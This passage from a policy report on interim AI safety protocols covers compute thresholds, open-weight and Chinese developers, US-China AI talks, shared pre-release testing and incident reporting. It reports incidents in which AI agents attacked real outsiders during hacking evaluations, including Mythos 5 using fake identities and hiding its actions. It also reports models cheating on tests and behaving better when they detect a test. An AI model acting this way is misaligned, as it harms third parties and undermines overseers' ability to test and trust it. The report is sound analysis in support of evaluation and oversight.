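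No training threshold accounts for the compute used to run a model. A model can often solve harder problems if it works for longer or if many copies divide up the work. Amodei's second reason for slowing down is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the code-sharing site Hugging Face. The size of the swarm a company can run depends on how many chips it has, and two companies with identical models can have very different numbers of chips.

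### Open-weight developers

Some duties become impractical once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer cannot recall the copies, cut off an abusive user or see what people are doing with the model. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Duties such as monitoring a model after release, as in the Accord, or obeying an emergency halting order, as in the SAFE AI Act, are workable only if the developer controls the computers the model runs on.

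Safeguards are also easy to remove. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A compute threshold will rarely cover someone who does this. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute. In the worked example, that would be 8 × 10^24 operations, far more than removing safety training requires.

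Other duties apply to open-weight developers without difficulty, since they can choose their training data, write a safety framework, test a model before publishing it and report what they found. Testing matters more for them than for other developers because they cannot withdraw a flawed model once they have published it. The EU's law roughly follows this reasoning, excusing open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

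The developers complain that rules written around the largest closed companies would shut them out. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because a few powerful labs in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote him as warning against rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Gomez has a commercial interest too, but the worry is reasonable. A requirement to monitor every user would effectively ban publishing weights, even if nobody intended to. Drafters could avoid this by requiring more testing before an open release instead of monitoring after it.

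SAFA, the planned industry standards body, is expected to do the reverse. Meta and many open-weight developers would fall outside its first round of assessments, according to Li Jia (李佳) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting from September 2026. They could come under its standards later if their models reached a capability threshold set by SAFA itself. Membership rules were still undecided, but Li reports fears that the body would become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers would have little say in its standards. A developer left out of the first round would avoid the assessments, but it would also be absent while the founders decide what they contain.

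### Chinese developers

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best public American models. They are probably even further behind the frontier, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models.

American chip controls are meant to keep that distance from closing. Chinese companies had got around limits on importing advanced chips by renting them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown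 threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot has an interest in saying so, but losing access would almost certainly slow its releases. As a side effect, scarce chips push Chinese developers towards efficient designs like Kimi K2's, which compute thresholds are worst at catching.

Some Chinese developers have already taken steps on safety. The state's security assessments deal largely with political content, but in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments, including red-teaming, under a national industry alliance. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

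This kind of safeguard suits an open-weight model because users can remove a trained refusal more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. But the model's predecessor had scored 33%, so even the reduced version was far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the model's release. An interim protocol could have outside testers examine a model during such a delay, while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

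### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI incidents in earnest in September 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington within days, and by 26 September both sides had confirmed a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, which the press likened to the Cold War nuclear hotline. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

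A hotline is useful only if someone answers it and both sides know when to call. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments should make a habit of talking before they need an emergency line. Bessent seems to have wanted something similar, since he expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

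The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The most concrete result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent described afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise is broader, but it doesn't oblige either country's developers to do anything.

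### From narrow bans to a full pause

Amodei's September essay ranks the agreements that the United States might reach with rival governments by difficulty. Huamani and Chan describe four levels.

1. **Narrow bans.** Governments prohibit certain obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons with AI or letting users do so.
2. **Testing before release.** Governments require tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, perhaps through a global standards body.
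3. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Governments restrict how fast AI systems may develop better versions of themselves.
4. **Full pacing or a pause.** Governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

The order makes sense given what each side gives up and what it would have to see. A government loses almost nothing by banning AI-made bioweapons, which most states have already renounced by treaty. Shared testing means letting foreigners, or at least a common body, learn what a country's best models can do. A speed limit would require inspectors to know what is happening inside the companies' research programmes, which the companies guard even from one another.

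Amodei defends the speed limit by comparing it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with its deterrent. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. But the speed limit would be harder to verify than those treaties, because American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, and no satellite can show how fast a model is improving its successor. Large data centres are visible, so inspectors might find it easier to verify a cap on chips than a cap on progress, but that would be a different and less precise agreement.

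Amodei is much more doubtful about the strictest measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that, a week later, he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

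Other governments have mostly aimed at the second level. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a statement issued on 21 September 2026 before the leaders' week at the UN General Assembly, calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The copy published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) lists leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later the count was 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control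 call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The wording on testing is odd, since a company cannot make a test mandatory for itself, and the statement does not identify who would. The larger weakness is that neither the United States nor China, where nearly all frontier developers are based, took part (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). The signatories have some leverage as customers. The AI Act applies to any model offered in the EU, wherever its developer is based. A group that includes Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore could also make access to its markets depend on common tests, but so far it has not. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November, is another statement of shared responsibility. It states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

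### Whether an agreement without China is useless

One argument is that the agreement would be useless because, if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the Chinese companies would catch up, and the world would end up with equally powerful models from developers the agreement does not bind. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, whom Huamani and Chan quote, thinks the international cooperation needed to prevent this is "highly unrealistic".

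If only the covered companies slow down, they can't gain more time for safety work than the lead they give up. Suppose they lead by six months and slow to half speed while a rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after 12 months, during which the leaders make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six months for safety work. If they slow only to three-quarters speed, the rival catches up after 24 months, the leaders make 18 months' worth of progress, and the gain is still six months.

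If chip controls hold the rival to three-quarters speed while the leaders go at half speed, the rival needs 24 months to catch up, and the gain doubles to 12 months. A rival that relies on distilling the leaders' models would also slow down when they do. These are toy numbers, and progress is not even from month to month, but they suggest that chip controls and a domestic slowdown work better together than either does alone.

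Whether that much time is enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so China probably has to be part of the deal. He would pause as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. No evidence settles how many years it would take. If Lifland's estimate is right, a domestic agreement is still a worthwhile first step, because he thinks a few extra months would be worth having.

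The argument also assumes that falling behind China, even briefly, would be a disaster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's case for the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". The danger depends on which abilities the lead is in, how long it lasts, and whether a somewhat better model turns into military power without the factories and energy to support it.

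Interim protocols mostly ask for testing, disclosure and outside access rather than a slowdown. These measures take a developer some time but don't erase its lead. How much they help when only some developers are covered depends on the kind of danger, and misuse is the harder case. If one company blocks requests for help with a cyberattack and an equally capable open-weight model does not, the attacker will use the open-weight model. Rules for American companies then only delay the danger by the months it takes others to catch up, although software makers can use those months to fix their products.

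Loss of control, by contrast, is most likely to begin with the most capable models, which American companies build. The testing incidents that prompted the Accord came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Chinese developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, but an agreement limited to the United States would have covered every developer known to have had one.

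## Agreeing on shared tests before release

Testing before release is probably the demand that developers accept most readily. It appears in the 2023 commitments, in the EU Code and in the statement that 20 countries signed before the UN meeting in September 2026. But two companies can promise to test for hacking ability and then use different tasks, model versions and definitions of a bad result. A shared protocol has to settle six things in order: the dangers to test for, the tasks, the version of the model with its tools and safeguards, how testers run the tests, the score that counts as dangerous, and the consequence of reaching it. Existing arrangements partly settle the first four and barely address the last two.

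### The arrangements that exist

The oldest government testing agreements date from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release that December, with access for a "limited period", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

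CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, by the time of its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. The announcement doesn't list the tasks or set a minimum period of access or a pass mark. CAISI may also be short of resources. Li reports that some of the people planning SAFA doubt CAISI can keep up with the testing frontier models need, though they have not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself.

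The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has voluntary partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Before their release, it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and, in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". These organisations receive the model early, partly to strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure. The public gets it later still, so a developer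 may have to show the model to the government well over a month before the launch. Many summaries differ from the order's wording. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), for example, described vetting for up to a month before public release.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In July the companies and the government were negotiating benchmarks, review times and rules on who could use the models at home and abroad, according to The Default State's *Washington Wants Frontier AI Standards Without Frontier AI Laws*, which cites the Financial Times. The framework that the companies accepted in August is unpublished, so outsiders don't know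 how many days the government gets.

### Which dangers to test for

The order covers one danger, advanced hacking ability. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for it, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order does not cover biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, which are the other dangers in Anthropic's proposed law. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered.

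Hacking was an understandable place to start because Claude Mythos Preview had just alarmed governments and because hacking is about the easiest danger to test realistically. Testers can build a private network, hide a piece of data in it and see whether the model retrieves it. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so testers use exam questions and harmless laboratory work, then judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

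Testing how a model behaves is harder than testing what it can do, because the tester has to find out whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. AISI calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem". The best-known attempt by rival companies to test each other's models focused on how the models behave.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the kind of public interface that software developers use.

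OpenAI's tests fell into four groups. One group tested whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's. In one of these tests, the developer's instructions contain a password and the user tries to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In the tests of jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a model out of its safety training, the Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini, but they matched o3 in one scenario after OpenAI corrected the grading program's mistakes. In the scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it did not.

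Developers who share a test also need to agree on how to score it. In the hallucination tests, which check whether a model makes up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but got more answers wrong. Which models did better depends on how many refusals are as bad as one false answer, and Anthropic and OpenAI had not agreed on that.

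PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight, among other things. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reported no extreme misalignment in any model. On most measures, o3 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with harmful requests more than comparable Claude models did. Each company published some results that made its competitor look better, which counts in favour of the exercise.

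The results support only loose comparisons. OpenAI warned that it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's, and that its scenarios were deliberately difficult and did not show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. In one set of tests, OpenAI replayed to Claude, word for word, trick conversations that people had worked out by attacking OpenAI's models, so Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody looked for. Anthropic ran its tests in simulated settings with some safeguards off.

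OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models only after release, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time it published its results on 27 August. Relations between the companies were also strained. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service. Having to let a competitor examine an unreleased model is a much larger commercial risk than letting it examine a released one. This is a good reason to give the job to a government body or an independent evaluator, and OpenAI pointed to CAISI and AISI as places to develop standard testing software.

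### Which version of the model, and how hard to try

A protocol needs to include tests of a model with its safeguards both on and off, because a company may rely on those safeguards to justify releasing a dangerous model. The first test shows what an ordinary customer could do with the model, and the second shows what someone could do if they had stolen it or found a way round the safeguards.

Developers also keep training a model while outsiders test it, so the released version may differ from the tested one. The protocol needs a rule on how large a change requires a new test.

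The measured ability depends heavily on the tools, instructions and time that a tester gives the model. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the usual limit on computing power changed how capable a model appeared, how hard the tasks it could solve were, and even how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model succeeds at an attack 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

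1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

If a model succeeds at a task in 20% of independent attempts, a test that allows one attempt would record that rate, but an attacker who could try ten times would succeed 89% of the time. In practice attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to get stuck in the same place, but the difference between one attempt and ten is still large. A developer can keep its score low by not trying hard, so the protocol has to fix the budget and the number of attempts.

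Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a way the testers did not intend has not shown the skill they wanted to measure, and someone has to read the run records to notice this.

### Keeping the tasks secret and difficult

If testers publish their questions, the questions end up in training data, and a model can score well because it was trained on the answers. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote new grade-school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Several families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, although the strongest models' scores barely dropped.

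Keeping the June order's benchmark classified should prevent leaks, but it also stops outside scientists from finding mistakes in it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some examples, keep the scored tasks secret, and have an independent reviewer check them. Each task also becomes a little less secret whenever a tester runs it on the developer's own servers.

Secret tasks still become less useful as models improve. Three of the models in the 2025 exercise got full marks on the password test, so it could not distinguish between them. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had quickened. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. Testers can write harder tasks, but then they can't compare a new model directly with an old one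 unless they run both models on the old and new tests.

AISI was making such a comparison, between an old simulated network and a new one, when one of its tests went wrong.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise of 122 runs with seven models. In each run, an AI agent had to solve a hacking challenge on its own. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents open internet access to download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the challenge and targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

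In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

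AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve by permitted means, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

Open internet access and the absence of filters made the test informative but also dangerous. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building monitoring that can block an agent during a run. These measures seem right, though restricting access makes a test less like a real attack. A shared protocol should therefore include rules on containment, which the existing agreements do not publicly mention.

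A fault in a shared test could also affect every developer required to use it. All four of Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents occurred in evaluations from a single outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents.

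In October, AISI's researchers examined why Mythos 5 had attacked (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They recreated the moment just before the malicious submission, using simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet. They then edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even after 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

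This is the investigation's most important result for anyone designing a shared test. Mythos 5 would have done well on a questionnaire about right and wrong. The problem appeared only during a long, difficult task, and long tasks are the most expensive kind to run.

### When a model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would attack someone who was not part of the task.

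| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
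| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models got 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attempt it. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was wrong or outside its task, which is more reassuring, unless it had detected that it was being tested.

That possibility affects the newer Anthropic models in particular. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its behaviour. The later Anthropic models mentioned this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

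A model can also notice that its surroundings are fake, which can push the result the other way. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up. If it attacked because it had concluded that nothing was real, the 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do outside a simulation. The researchers still counted the attacks as failures, which was reasonable because Astra's instructions did not allow them even in the simulation. In July, Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated when the target was a real person.

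In an experiment from November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark for agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This is only an early sign, because the work took a couple of days and the chart covers one task. But if a shared test allowed cheating in up to 25% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass only when told it was being tested.

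Testers can make simulations more realistic, compare test results with records of real use, and read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. All three require more access than developers give customers.

### How many tasks a threshold needs

Even with a perfect test, chance affects the score. Suppose a protocol treats a model as dangerous if it can complete 25% of a certain kind of hacking task. Testers set 50 tasks and the model completes 10, or 20%. The 50 are only a sample of the tasks they could have set, so the model's true success rate may be higher or lower. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

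margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.11

The interval runs from about 9% to 31%, with the threshold well inside it. The test has neither shown that the model is over the line nor ruled it out. To narrow the margin to three points either way, testers can turn the formula round:

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03² ≈ 680

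That is nearly 14 times as many tasks. If the score stayed at 20%, the interval would be 17% to 23%, below the threshold. Testers would need only about 250 tasks to bring the top of the interval down to 25%.

Running hundreds of simulated company networks costs much more than asking hundreds of quiz questions. AISI has released a tool that reduces this cost by testing more where a result is still uncertain and stopping where it is precise enough. Real studies of difficult behaviour often have samples closer to the 50 in the example. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, and the same formula gives a range of 9% to 33%. For the 3 attacks in 25 runs, a version of the formula suited to small samples gives about 4% to 30%.

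The formula also assumes that one run does not affect another. This was false in July, when an agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Testing for rare behaviour requires even larger samples. If a model does nothing wrong in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. In a product with a million sessions a day, that would be 10,000 failures.

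A protocol therefore has to state who bears the burden of proof. The model in the example, with its 10 successes, passes if testers must prove that it is over the threshold but fails if the developer must prove that it is under. Companies will want the first rule and cautious regulators the second, and the choice may matter more than whether the threshold is 20% or 25%.

### Why common tests don't lead to common thresholds

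OpenAI praised the 2025 exercise and wanted testing to be more standardised, but companies have shown much less interest in a common pass mark. Under both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, each company decides for itself how much risk it will accept.

Developers resist shared thresholds partly for commercial reasons. A company can explain a bad test result, dispute it or quietly fix the problem, but with a binding threshold, the same result would mean a delay or an expensive new safeguard. Models also have different strengths, so any single threshold would delay some companies more than others. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and a binding common threshold would remove that option.

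There is also a reasonable scientific objection to agreeing on shared tests. Nobody knows what score on a hacking test corresponds to a real increase in successful attacks. Safeguards also differ, so a company that monitors its users closely might safely release a model that another company could not.

The companies' own frameworks differ widely. The table compares the versions in force in spring 2025, at the level where each company would first have to strengthen its protections.

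| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain and use a weapon | Significantly helps someone with few resources, leading to mass casualties | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Cyberattacks | No fixed threshold; further study | Cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by about ten times or more | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself |
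| AI research | Fully automates the work of a junior remote researcher at the company | Speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |

The three companies' thresholds for weapons are fairly close. All three concern help for people who could not otherwise make such weapons, so a shared test of how much a model helps novices could serve all three companies. They would still have to agree on what to compare the model with. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, while a company that compared its model with whatever is available today could always argue that a rival's model already gives the same help.

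The definitions in the other two rows differ much more. A model could do everything a junior researcher does without doubling the pace of progress, because a shortage of chips or good ideas might still hold the work back. That model would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. In hacking, a model might find flaws by itself, which would be enough to meet OpenAI's threshold, without making a major attack ten times cheaper. No percentage score on a common test would correspond neatly to all of these definitions.

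None of the rows covers what Mythos 5 did in July, when the danger came from the model's own conduct rather than a malicious user. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) noted that Anthropic's policy had come into force mainly because of serious human misuse. Companies might find it easier to agree on a shared threshold for unauthorised model behaviour, since none has yet written much of its own policy around one.

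The NSA's threshold under the June order is the closest thing the United States has to a shared threshold. It is classified, and crossing it only makes a model eligible for a voluntary scheme.

### What happens when a model fails

On paper, the tests have very few consequences for developers. The June order rules out mandatory approval, and the White House went further in a social media post, where it denied overseeing AI models at all and called that level of control government overreach, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. NIST says the results of CAISI's tests encourage "voluntary product improvements". If ARI is right that the administration has been holding back releases anyway, companies face a consequence that none of these texts describes.

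AISI has no power to stop a release either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulations run before its release, the model attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. OpenAI still released it. The testers had turned off filters designed to block this behaviour, so the finding applies to the model rather than the finished product, and the release does not prove that OpenAI ignored the warning. But without an agreed rule, nobody outside the company can tell whether the filters were good enough.

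The European Commission has the clearest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though it would normally do this after the model is on the market.

A protocol could set out milder steps in advance. A first failure might lead to a second test with a larger sample. If that test confirmed the failure, the developer might have to strengthen its safeguards and have them tested. The protocol could also allow a limited release, drawing on the June order's idea of trusted partners. A model that crosses the hacking threshold could go first to the people who defend hospitals, banks and power networks, and to everyone else once the developer had shown that its safeguards worked. The developer would still have some customers during the delay, which makes this easier to accept than a ban.

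## Agreeing on what to disclose and which incidents to report

Agreeing on the consequences of a failed test achieves little if nobody outside the company hears about the failure. Several of the most serious failures of 2026 happened inside companies during testing. A protocol therefore has to specify what developers disclose, how soon, and to whom. The public, regulators and rival developers can each use different information.

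### Who can use what

The public can mostly check whether a company does what it promised by comparing the promises in its safety framework with the evidence in its system cards and risk reports. Companies publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, a company such as Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. Few people read these documents, but journalists and outside researchers do, and they find mistakes.

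A regulator can also use information that a company can't safely publish, such as an incident report written before anyone knows the cause, or details of how the company uses its strongest unreleased model. The regulator can ask follow-up questions and compare several companies' answers if it has staff who understand them.

Rival developers need warnings about problems such as a new jailbreak or a flaw in software they all run. A warning has to be fast and technical, but it doesn't need to identify who was at fault.

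### The existing channels

Developers warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information on flaws in models, attacks on models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The sharing is voluntary, and the companies' lawyers helped define its scope. The Forum has since reported in its *Progress Update* that members exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

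The Forum's members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony to Congress by its executive director, Meserole (2026). xAI and all Chinese developers were absent. The agreement is also poorly suited to accidents. If a company's own model breaks into someone else's computers, the company has not obviously found a flaw in a model or suffered an attack on one, though it may have learned something about a dangerous capability. The Forum treats incident reporting as a separate activity, in which a company informs an authority within a set time after the event.

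The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes online companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The G7 governments agreed on the code in October 2023, and the OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, answered in the first round. The questions cover risk assessment, security, incident management and other practices, so a company can describe how it handles incidents without disclosing any.

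The OECD separately keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Meta's 2026 accident, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), has a summary labeled as AI-generated. Such a monitor helps researchers count incidents, but only after they are public.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form need only cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also normally submit a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter, as METR explains in its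 guide to the rules.

The European Code of Practice calls for much more. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, a company must file an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrections. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code allows five days from when the company learns that its model was involved.

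### From the first warning to the full report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment that was meant to have no internet access. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

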